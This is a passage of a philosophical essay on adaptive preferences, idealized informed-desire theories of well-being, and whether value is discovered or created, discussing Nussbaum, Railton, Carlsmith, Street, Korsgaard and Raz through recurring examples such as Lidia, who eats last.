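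Elster contrasts the fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. These people usually learn to think more of what they have, rather than less of what they lack. Elster also suggests that a preference cannot be the product of necessity if the person was free to do something else. People who cannot have children and come to love a life without them may be like the fox, or they may have discovered something good. If they later have the chance to adopt, think about it seriously and decline, it becomes much more likely that they discovered something good.

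Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and injustice in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti knew the beatings were bad, but she seems to have regarded them as something wives have to bear, not as a violation of her rights. Her case is uncomfortable for Frankfurt's account because he says in his 2005 lecture that people can take responsibility for their attitudes in "weary resignation" as well as with approval, and a resigned woman may have no tendency left to change anything.

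Nussbaum thinks people are sometimes better off for adapting, as when children who want to fly like birds give up the idea. To tell such cases from Vasanti's, she checks what people have adapted to against a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, such as being healthy and safe from violence. On this approach, Vasanti's acceptance is a poor guide to what she is owed, whether or not that acceptance is her own.

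Serene Khader agrees that such preferences are bad for the people who have them, but in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) she denies that these people have lost the ability to think for themselves. She defines adaptive preferences as ones that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to examine them. Many are sensible choices among bad options, and a person can hold one and still use good judgment in the rest of her life.

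Suppose a woman called Lidia eats last, after her husband and sons, and often goes hungry. She may do this only to avoid a quarrel, in which case she doesn't value eating last and would stop if it became safe. Or she may sincerely believe that a good wife takes the smallest share. She learned this from her mother, in a village where food was short, and she has thought about it and approves. By most of the tests philosophers have proposed, this value is her own, even though it is making her ill.

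Calling the value inauthentic would give outsiders an excuse to ignore what Lidia says, but accepting it as hers does not mean they should leave her hungry. Khader recommends improving people's conditions and discussing their preferences with them, without forcing them to change. If Lidia had enough food in the house and some money of her own, she might start eating with the others, or she might keep eating last and explain why.

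## Whether a better-informed self already settles what one values

By most tests, Lidia's belief that a good wife eats last is her own. Whether eating last is good for her is a separate question, which we could try to answer by imagining that she knew more. She might learn what years of hunger do to a body, how families eat in other villages, and what her sons would think if they knew how often she went without. If a Lidia who knew all this would want to eat with the others, many philosophers would say that doing so is good for her, whatever she believes now.

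"Idealization" here means imagining a person with more information, clearer thought or fewer biases to ask what that person would value. This approach leaves people something to discover, because Lidia can be wrong about what is good for her and later find this out. But she would be learning about her own desires and how they would change under idealization, so the approach doesn't require the assumption that worth exists apart from people.

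### From what people want to what they would want

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how philosophers arrived at this view by correcting a simpler one, that something is good for a person if and only if they desire it. The simpler view fails for someone who wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. Philosophers turned instead to what the person would desire with full information. They then added that the person must be able to understand the information, know from experience what each possible life would be like, and reason well about means and ends.

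Someone with all these advantages would differ greatly from the person we started with. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants a hard mathematical problem to work on, but this tells us little about a good life for the labourer. In 1986 Peter Railton dealt with this difficulty by treating the informed self as an adviser. His definition is roughly:

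X is good for a person if and only if that person, with full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and no errors of reasoning, would want their actual self to want X.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows both and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them. *Facts and values* (Railton, 2003), first published in 1986, restricts the account to what is good for people or desirable as an end, and leaves moral and aesthetic value aside.

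Lonnie could learn what is good for him by drinking some water and feeling better, without consulting Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self. Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, notes that facts about a person's dispositions make claims about their informed self true. In Lonnie's case, these facts include how his body responds to milk and water. In *Naturalism and prescriptivity* (1989), Railton points out that when a person becomes less prone to bursts of enthusiasm and disappointment, we sometimes explain the change by saying that experience has taught him what is good for him.

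Lonnie is an easy case, however, because he wants to feel better all along. The information gives him a better means to an end he already has. Lidia might have to give up something she values for its own sake, and it is less obvious that information could give her a reason to do that.

Richard Brandt thought information could also correct people's ends. In 1979 he proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) describes as exposing desires to as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. According to Velleman (1988), the person repeatedly and vividly pictures each relevant fact, and a fact is relevant only if its content affects particular desires. Brandt called the desires a person would have afterwards rational, and he proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire". Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. By Brandt's definition,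 his aversion is irrational if it fades as he pictures how rarely dogs bite, but rational if it persists, even if he badly wants to be rid of it.

Vividness can also mislead. The woman who enjoyed escamoles until she imagined the larvae squirming might lose her taste for them completely if she pictured this fifty times. She would have learned nothing new about whether they were good for her.

Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts, while Railton requires full information. Brandt's requirement is easier to meet, but Loeb objected that it makes a person's good depend on the science of their day (quoted in gwern's *Against utilitarianism*). If Lonnie had travelled in 1600, there might have been no established fact about dehydration to put him off milk, but milk would have harmed him just as much.

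David Lewis (1999) applied idealization to values in general. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to desire it, and his ideal condition was imagining it as fully and accurately as possible. Jane, who pinched herself to stay awake at concerts, already wanted to love music. Lewis would ask whether she would still want to love it if she could imagine perfectly what a life of loving it would be like.

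Lewis's theory appeals to what "we" are disposed to value, which creates a difficulty if people are disposed to value different things. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses what dispositional theories should say in that case. Lewis also admitted that his theory came uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

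### Why more information should count

David Enoch objected in 2005 that if desires make things good, it may seem odd to prefer the desires of a better-informed self who doesn't exist. He used the example of a watch. Changing its battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, no reading could be wrong, and a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Enoch argued that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there is already a right answer for them to reach, and theories that say desires make things good deny this.

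Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that the facts to get right are facts about what the options are like. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would make each other miserable. Sobel argues that, in a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would actually have. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester makes sure the taster is equally hungry each time, has her clean her palate between flavours and varies their order. The tester can do all this without knowing beforehand which flavour should win.

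This is a good reply to Enoch, though it supports only some kinds of idealization. It explains why Lonnie-Plus should know what milk does to a dehydrated person, but not why an informed self should also be calmer, more consistent or more sympathetic than the real person, as many versions of the theory require.

### Comparing all the lives one might lead

Comparing lives is harder than comparing ice creams in the taste test. A taster can rinse her mouth, but a person who has lived one life cannot begin the next as if nothing had happened. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who had experienced many possible first kisses could no longer find out what another would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. The order of the experiences therefore affects what she can learn from them, and no order lets her have them all as first kisses.

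Sobel argued in 1994 that this was a serious problem for full-information theories. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument by considering two ways in which an informed self might sample lives. If she lived them one after another and remembered each, her memories would affect how she experienced the later ones. She might instead forget each life before starting the next, which would let her experience each one fresh. But she might then judge the same two lives differently at different times, and we would need some way to decide which judgement counted.

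Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argues that the adviser they need may not be coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but a person who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to take on each character in turn. Norlin calls such an adviser "chameleon-like" because she would have no personality of her own left to make her prefer one life to the other.

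Several writers have tried to make the adviser's task easier. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Gerald Beaulieu thinks an adviser with enough memory could appreciate different points of view, and Anton Tupa thinks she could judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. *Against utilitarianism* itself proposes that the difficulty disappears if we let the adviser make mistakes.

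That last proposal suits an adviser whom people consult for guidance, but not one whose desires make things good. If Lonnie-Plus's wishes determine what is good for Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus cannot be mistaken about it. To say that he erred, we would need some other account of Lonnie's good, and then we could use that account without Lonnie-Plus.

Norlin himself suggests requiring the adviser to know less. He points out that Rosati's objections apply to a person who knows everything about her options, not to one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. This avoids assuming an impossible mind, but a person with limited capacity could learn many different things. If what she learns first affects how she sees the rest, defenders of even a modest theory have to specify which informed self they mean.

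Rosati also doubts that a person must care what the adviser wants. A tactless woman's informed self would feel the hurt that her remarks cause, and would want her to be gentler. But if the woman lacks that sympathy, she may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self who craves it. Rosati also argues that these theories identify people with their current motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has some reason to listen, but the reply does not help if she has no such wish.

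Shemmer objects that the definition doesn't explain how the adviser should decide what to want for the actual person. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that doesn't make sweeping good for the neighbour. Lonnie's example works because we assume that Lonnie-Plus wishes him well. Yet wishing someone well means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. He would like his actual self to convert too, but his actual self might reasonably reject every argument he has.

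Even after listing many of these problems, Sobel still thought that informed-desire accounts of a person's good were the most plausible available.

### No fixed place where values are written

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to accept a general version of the view that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for them. In a 2021 essay he argues that a better-informed self usually can't settle what is valuable for a person, even if such a self is possible. He compares people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written its only goal, making paperclips, into a fixed slot. They could make Clippy much cleverer and check the slot to make sure its goal had not changed. But they would not need to make Clippy cleverer to find out what it valued, because they could read the slot.

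Carlsmith thinks people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, many of which conflict, rather than a single slot that holds their values. Idealization therefore has to make these consistent, not just preserve existing values and add information. According to the theory, the result is what they value, so a great deal depends on which procedure is used.

Suppose Samir gives a third of his salary to charity. He hears of a novel that has turned many generous people into egoists, and he has good evidence that it would do the same to him. Carlsmith uses a novel like this as an example, and imagines that it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If a better-informed Samir has read it, he is an egoist. One could say that the book has shown him a more attractive way to live, or that it has brainwashed him. After reading it, Samir would say the first, but he would say so even if he had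 been brainwashed.

The order in which Samir learns things could matter as much as what he learns. If he reads the novel at twenty, he may later find accounts of famine relief sentimental, but if he works in a refugee camp first, he may find the novel shallow. Two versions of Samir could therefore read and see exactly the same things and still end up with different values. Carlsmith points out that ordinary values often depend on accidents of this kind. For example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her and begins to read Seneca.

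Samir therefore needs a way to choose among procedures. Carlsmith considers several and finds a problem with each.

Samir has reason to give priority to full information, since it would leave him nothing to learn from the world, but he could still have to decide how much the people he helps and the pleasures he gives up should each count. If there is no worth outside people for him to detect, no fact will decide this for him. Full information would also require an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to build tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the giant version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether the giant has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

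Samir could instead choose a procedure by his present attitudes. He admires open-mindedness, which is a reason to read the novel, and he treasures his generosity, which is a reason not to, so his attitudes conflict about the procedure too. Even if he decided that open-minded people should read whatever they can, he could change his mind when he saw that he would lose his generosity by doing so. He might reasonably conclude that he had trusted open-mindedness too much. To stop him from reconsidering, we would have to treat his present opinion about procedures as infallible while allowing that his other opinions may be wrong.

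We can't settle which procedure to use by asking which one Samir would choose if he were better informed, because we can't identify the better-informed Samir until we have chosen a procedure for informing him. Carlsmith compares the attempt to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote using the best one. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* raises the related question of whether people's own responses determine which conditions give their ends authority.

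We might at least require that anyone who goes through a procedure be glad afterward to have done so. This requirement excludes very little, because people can come to approve of almost any process that gives them values by which it looks good. Samir is glad of his choice whether he reads the novel or leaves it on the shelf, and Beth might be grateful to the dean's brainwashers a year after they changed her.

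Adding more checks does not solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step. He wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. In practice people have to stop somewhere, but any stopping point seems arbitrary if the result is supposed to define what is valuable for them.

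### When there is nothing left to consult

Carlsmith concludes that some choices must create a person's values rather than conform to an existing standard. He imagines someone who believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. By her own standard, she should now do whatever she would do in this situation, but what she would do is whatever she should. She can leave this circle only by choosing. The essay draws on the work of Ruth Chang, whose account of commitment is one attempt to explain what such a choice could add.

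Carlsmith thinks these choices also come before all the information is in. Samir has to decide which books to trust and which of his feelings to treat as biases, and each decision helps determine who he becomes. This view is closer to Sartre's than to the idea of an expert adviser, though Carlsmith gives information a much larger role than Sartre does.

He admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can be neither an attempt to meet a standard nor arbitrary. He expects that we can at least distinguish such a choice from picking between two identical haystacks, because the chooser is not indifferent. That is true, but it is not enough, since someone with a sudden urge to shout in a library is not indifferent either, and we would not say that giving in to the urge creates a value.

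Carlsmith goes further and claims that people may reject an idealized self even if every procedure leads to the same one. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend is free to refuse to become like that.

I find this less clearly a case of creation. If the friend refuses because he already hates cruelty, he is discovering that the procedures that led to Voldemort gave too little weight to something he cares about. If nothing in him objected to Voldemort, it is hard to see why he would refuse. The argument is stronger for people like Samir, who have attachments on both sides and nothing that settles how much each should count.

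It also doesn't affect Lonnie's case. Carlsmith accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get something they already value, and that information can correct the mistake.

### Whether the differences matter

Informed selves might agree more often than these examples suggest. Perhaps both versions of Samir would reach the same values if they read and thought enough, in whatever order. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, but nobody has shown it. One commenter on his essay describes an argument for relying on it anyway: a person gains by following their informed selves if those selves agree, and loses nothing if they disagree. The commenter replies that a person with firm convictions does have something to lose. Samir, for example, could give up his generosity for values that depended on which book he happened to read first.

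A person's better-informed selves may not need to agree completely to settle some of what that person values. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagreed about much else. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly says that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, we can say that neither is better for the person and still rule out the lives that none of those selves would recommend.

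Tolerating disagreement works well for Lidia's health. She would probably stop going hungry under almost any procedure that gave her enough food, accurate information and the freedom to speak. It helps less with what kind of wife she wants to be, because her informed selves might never agree about that.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that people could idealize themselves in small steps, each approved by the self before it. He considers this a useful guide to what is good, not a definition of it. A person would first fix whatever most obviously stands in the way of clear thinking, then let the improved self decide what to do next. Lidia might first eat properly for a few months. She could then decide whether to visit her cousin in the city and, after the visit, whether to talk to her husband.

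The early steps are easy to accept because Lidia can understand them before she takes them, whereas nobody can understand a galaxy-sized mind in advance. But Christiano thinks the method soon becomes less useful, because once people have dealt with the most obvious problems, they have to decide which kinds of improvement are best, and even the simple steps involve some value judgement.

Small steps can also add up to a change that the person would have refused at the start. Samir might agree to read a mild essay against charity, then a stronger one, and then the novel, with each reading changing him enough to approve of the next. To prevent this, he could also require that his original self would approve of every step. But then he could learn only what he would accept given his present generosity, and he would have to decide for himself whether to limit his learning in this way.

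## Whether worth itself is found or made

Suppose Lidia eats properly for a few months, talks to her cousin in the city, and comes to think it unjust that women in her village go hungry so that men can eat. She thinks the custom was unjust all along, even when she approved of it, which is a stronger claim than that she would want a larger share if she were better informed. Jane, who used to pinch herself to stay awake at concerts, may likewise come to think that the music was beautiful before she could appreciate it.

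Both women have a new attitude that their own efforts helped create. It is harder to say whether they also discovered something. The injustice and the beauty may have been there for anyone to find, people may have made them, or people may only imagine them.

### Worth as something to recognise

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the view that at least some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. By this definition Railton is not a realist about Lonnie's good, because he makes it depend on what a fully informed Lonnie would want.

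If realists are right, Lidia has created an attitude, her objection to eating last, but has discovered that the practice is unjust. If she had for years resented eating last without admitting it, she might have discovered the attitude too. On this view, her objection could not have made the practice unjust. People can create good things, such as a well or a quartet, but realists deny that thinking something good can make it good.

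Realism fits the way people deliberate. Lidia asks herself whether the custom is fair as if she could get the answer wrong. The philosopher Alex Worsnip summarises an argument that David Enoch built on this in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). We are justified in believing in some things, such as electrons, because we need them to explain what we observe. Enoch argues that we are also justified in believing in irreducible truths about what we ought to do, because we cannot deliberate without them.

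One might object that needing something to be true is no evidence that it is. A prisoner planning an escape needs there to be a way out, but his cell may not have one. Enoch answers that the prisoner can give up planning, whereas nobody can give up deliberating about what to do. This explains why we keep relying on such truths, but it is less clear that it gives us evidence for them.

### Colouring the world

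David Hume thought that people add worth to the world, which philosophers call projection. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that reason discovers objects as they really are, while taste gilds or stains them with colours borrowed from our feelings. On this view, Jane hears the same notes that bored her in September, but because they now please her, she takes the beauty to be in the music.

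Jane could still have something to discover. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a wine and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Similarly, a practised listener may hear a theme return in the cello when a beginner does not. On Hume's view, the quartet contains the features that please good listeners, though not the beauty itself, and Jane can miss those features.

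Hume gave a different account of justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property. He thought it grew out of conventions, much as two men in a boat come to row in time without promising to. People first followed the rules because everyone gained, and later came to approve of following them. If he was right, earlier generations made justice, and people born later learn rules that already exist. This account does not fit Lidia's complaint very well, because the custom she objects to is one of her village's conventions.

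In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that when people call a custom unjust, they mean that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks. But he held that nothing is wrong in that way, so what they say is false. Philosophers call this view error theory. Mackie thought we make a similar mistake when a fungus disgusts us and we treat foulness as a quality of the fungus.

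Mackie gave two main arguments against objective worth. Moral codes differ between societies, and he thought this was easier to explain if people approve of the way of life they grew up with than if some societies perceive worth badly. He also argued that objective worth would be very strange. Merely recognising it would have to give people a motive to act, and they would need some special faculty to detect it.

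Realists have answers to both arguments. Moral codes may differ because circumstances differ, and people also disagree about matters of fact. Realists can also deny that recognising worth must motivate anyone. Lidia's husband might see that the custom is unjust and still eat first.

Mackie thought people needed moral rules to limit conflict and had to make these rules themselves. On his view, Lidia has not discovered an injustice, but she can help invent a better way of sharing food and then find out whether it works.

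### The comparison with colour

Hume used colour as an image of what we add to the world. John McDowell also compared worth with colour, in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Roughly, something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light, so we cannot explain redness without mentioning how things look to us. But a ripe tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and a colour-blind man who cannot tell it from a green one is missing a real difference between them. So redness depends on how human beings see, but not on what any one person thinks.

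McDowell thought that worth could depend on human responses in a similar way, except that a good thing merits a certain response, whereas a red thing causes people to see red. A convincing rubber snake causes fear without meriting it, and injustice merits anger even if hardly anyone in Lidia's village feels angry. On this view, Lidia has learned to perceive something that a creature without human feelings could not, and she might easily have missed it all her life.

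In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), David Wiggins suggests that such properties and our responses to them develop together. People laugh at something, argue about whether it is really funny, and notice more of what makes things funny, which changes what they laugh at next. Composers and listeners may have done the same over several centuries. If so, Jane has discovered a beauty that depends on human responses, including responses that earlier listeners refined.

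We can usually settle who sees colour well by asking what most people see in daylight. If we did the same with injustice, Lidia would have been wrong to call the custom unjust while most of her neighbours thought it fair. If we instead count only people who respond to injustice as it merits, we have to know what is unjust before we can identify them. McDowell and Wiggins accept this circle. They are not trying to define worth in value-free terms, and we cannot explain redness either without mentioning things that look red. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives Lidia no new way to persuade her neighbours. She will have to argue in the ordinary way, perhaps by asking the men whether they would think it fair to eat last.

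Human responses might also have been different. If people had evolved to approve of cruelty, the comparison with colour seems to imply that cruelty would have been good. A defender could reply that "good" refers to what merits approval given the responses we actually have, so cruelty would have been bad even then. Street thinks this kind of reply achieves little, because the people who approved of cruelty could define "good" by their own responses in the same way, and each group would then be right in its own sense.

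### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's main argument is that realists cannot explain how evolution is related to the truths they believe in. It has six steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which judgements people make about what is good and what they have reason to do.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about worth, or that it is related to them.
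3. If it is unrelated, most of our judgements are probably false, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had happened to push us towards the truth.
4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation: making these judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them to reproduce, whether or not the judgements were true.
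6. So realists must accept either that most of our judgements about worth are probably false or a poor scientific explanation.

To support the first step, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they should care more for their own children than for strangers and should return favours. Creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping more basic inclinations, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, which then influenced what people came to believe. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different views about infanticide.

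In the third step, Street considers realists who deny any relation between selection and the truth about worth. She compares them to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. If selection has distorted most of our judgements about worth, careful thought will not take us much closer to the truth, because we can test each judgement only by relying on others.

Derek Parfit supported the fourth step, suggesting that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured long necks in giraffes. Street asks how this ability would have helped. An animal that notices a predator is less likely to be eaten, but failing to notice an independent truth about worth carries no such danger. A simpler explanation is that parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of their children survived. This kind of explanation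 also covers our tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. That tendency cannot come from grasping the truth if, as many people now think, group membership is no reason to treat anyone worse.

Evolution probably had much less influence on Jane's love of string quartets. But Street thinks other causes raise the same problem if they influence our values enough and we can explain that influence without mentioning truths about worth. A charming teacher and months of repetition might explain Jane's love of a quartet whether or not the quartet is any good.

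### How realists reply

A few realists defend the fourth step. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail, so selection may have favoured people who could grasp moral truths.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch attacks the third step instead. Selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of those judgements will be roughly true. The match between their judgements and the truth is then no coincidence, even though our ancestors never detected any independent truths and did not make anything good by valuing it.

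Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If that claim is true, our judgements are roughly reliable, because evolution led us to favour many of the things that give us pleasure. If it is false, we are badly wrong about worth, and realists should admit it.

Street answers that such replies assume what they need to show. Selection would have led us to think that survival is good whether or not it is. She later compared realists who rely on such judgements to someone who insists he has won the New York Lottery with no evidence except his own conviction. Countless sets of values are consistent, and realists have no independent reason to think that ours is the one that matches the truth.

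Realists can reply that nobody could pass this test, since we cannot show even that our eyes are reliable without looking at something. Street can answer that we can at least explain why accurate sight helped animals survive, while realists have no comparable explanation of how anyone came to grasp independent truths about worth. Her argument shows that realists have to trust some judgement about worth that they cannot check without relying on other such judgements, though it does not prove that realism is false. Many people will be willing to trust the judgement that agony is bad without an independent check.

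Street discusses pain at length because it seems to be the realists' best example. After surgery or drugs, patients sometimes feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, but the sensation itself doesn't seem to give him one. If we say that it is no longer pain because he doesn't mind it, we admit that pain is bad partly because of an attitude. Some philosophers answer that leading realists never denied that the badness of pain depends on whether people dislike it. They claimed only that it doesn't depend on what people believe or judge about it.

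A different objection is that Street's argument would prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, describes a common response that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about reasons for action. Street is willing to accept it, and says in a note that she thinks the dilemma also applies to reasons for belief.

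Even if realists are right, people may have less to discover than they hope. Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that we know many truths about worth that do not depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Lidia could discover that the custom is unjust and still have to decide whether to eat with the men.

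### Valuing before worth

In Street's own view, valuing came before worth. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Creatures then began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they recognised any worth.

Her 2006 paper sketches one version of this view, and she later defended a version she called Humean constructivism. On this view, something is worthwhile for a person if her judgement that it is worthwhile would survive testing against her other values. Lidia may believe that nobody should go hungry in a house with enough food. If so, she could discover that her approval of eating last conflicted with something she already valued. She did not make the custom unjust by deciding that it was, but its injustice depends, for her, on values that evolution, her mother and her village happened to give her.

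If Lidia's husband has values that fit together just as well and support the custom, neither of them is mistaken. Street accepts this consequence even for a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no reason of his own to stop. The rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, given what we value.

Jane's case is less clear. Before she took the class, she was curious and trusted friends who loved music. If those values already supported a love of music, she has discovered something that was worthwhile for her, but if they did not settle whether music was worthwhile for her, her new attitude may have helped to create that worth.

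Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, which means they need reasons. They find reasons in descriptions under which they value themselves, such as nurse, mother or friend. Nadia stops at a patient's bed because she thinks of herself as a nurse. If she had never become a nurse, she would still have needed some such description, because she is human and cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard concludes that if Nadia treats being a nurse as a source of reasons, she must also value her own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so Nadia must value other people's humanity too.

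If Korsgaard's argument works, people create the worth of many things by choosing them, but discover that they were committed to the worth of humanity all along. Both stages of the argument are open to doubt. Nadia also needs oxygen to value anything, but that does not commit her to valuing oxygen for its own sake. And Lidia's husband could agree that his own humanity matters but deny that hers gives him any reasons. Korsgaard thinks he will find this hard to keep up, because if Lidia asks how he would like to go hungry, he has to treat her words as mere noise to avoid seeing her point. But he could understand her point and still not care.

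G. A. Cohen's Mafioso, who seems to will himself a reason to shoot his rival, raises the same difficulty. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang traces the objection to an early critic of Thomas Hobbes. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso does have a kind of obligation to his code, but would give up the code if he reflected far enough. Her reply succeeds only if valuing anything commits him to valuing his rival.

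### Worth that many people make and one person finds

In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) argues that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. He asks whether Joseph Haydn discovered a kind of excellence that nobody had noticed before when he transformed the string quartet. It seems odd to say that he did. Nobody could conduct an opera well before there were operas, or sacrifice a queen brilliantly before there was chess. The practices that sustain opera include performing it, teaching singers, buying recordings and arguing about productions.

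Once a practice has created a value, people who never took part can discover it. Raz points out that Greek tragedy and its particular excellence still exist, although the practices that created them ended long ago. A form of excellence can even be forgotten and then rediscovered through written records. When Jane learns to hear what is good in a Haydn quartet, she discovers a worth that composers, players and audiences made before she was born. She does not have to belong to their society, and she could be wrong about the music even if everyone she knows agrees with her.

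Raz distinguishes this from convention. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because people think they do. People also learn from their culture to appreciate lilies, but nobody thinks that other people's opinions make lilies beautiful. A quartet also needs a musical tradition behind it, but it is good because of how it sounds and how its parts fit together. Chang can therefore list Raz among the philosophers who think that reasons come from facts outside us, although Raz also thinks that people bring many values into existence.

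Practices do not guarantee that what they sustain is good. Lidia's village has a practice of praising wives who take the smallest share, but Raz would say this leaves open whether taking it is a virtue. We have to find out by ordinary argument, using everything we know. Practices can also create new evils. For example, the practice of close friendship made it possible to betray a close friend.

Raz exempts some kinds of worth from the thesis, including the beauty of sunsets, simple sensory pleasures, the value of people themselves, and justice, in the sense of not being treated unjustly. A woman can suffer injustice in a village where nobody has ever complained of it, so Lidia may have discovered something that no practice made. But Raz thinks that justice matters largely because it lets people pursue other good things. Never having murdered anyone can't give a life meaning the way being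 a teacher or a doctor can, and most of the things that can give a life meaning depend on social practices.

A realist might object that Haydn's contemporaries made no new worth, but only found new ways to make music beautiful, moving and clever, qualities that were already good. Raz agrees that particular kinds of excellence combine more general ones, but he thinks each combination sets its own standard. A good romantic comedy has to combine wit and generosity in a particular way. Features that make a Byzantine church good would spoil a Gothic one, yet both can be good buildings. The realist can call each standard a new application of an old value, and then the dispute may be mostly about how to count values. Either way, Jane can discover something that did not exist until people made it.

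A practice can also leave part of a value unsettled. Two great pianists may play the same Schubert sonata very differently, and Raz thinks neither interpretation has to be better. Some interpretations are wrong, but the practice does not determine a single right one. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, he adds that people are drawn to the same general values in different ways and develop new practices that modify those values. If Jane took up the cello and found a way of playing Haydn that other players copied, she would help change what later listeners can discover in his music.
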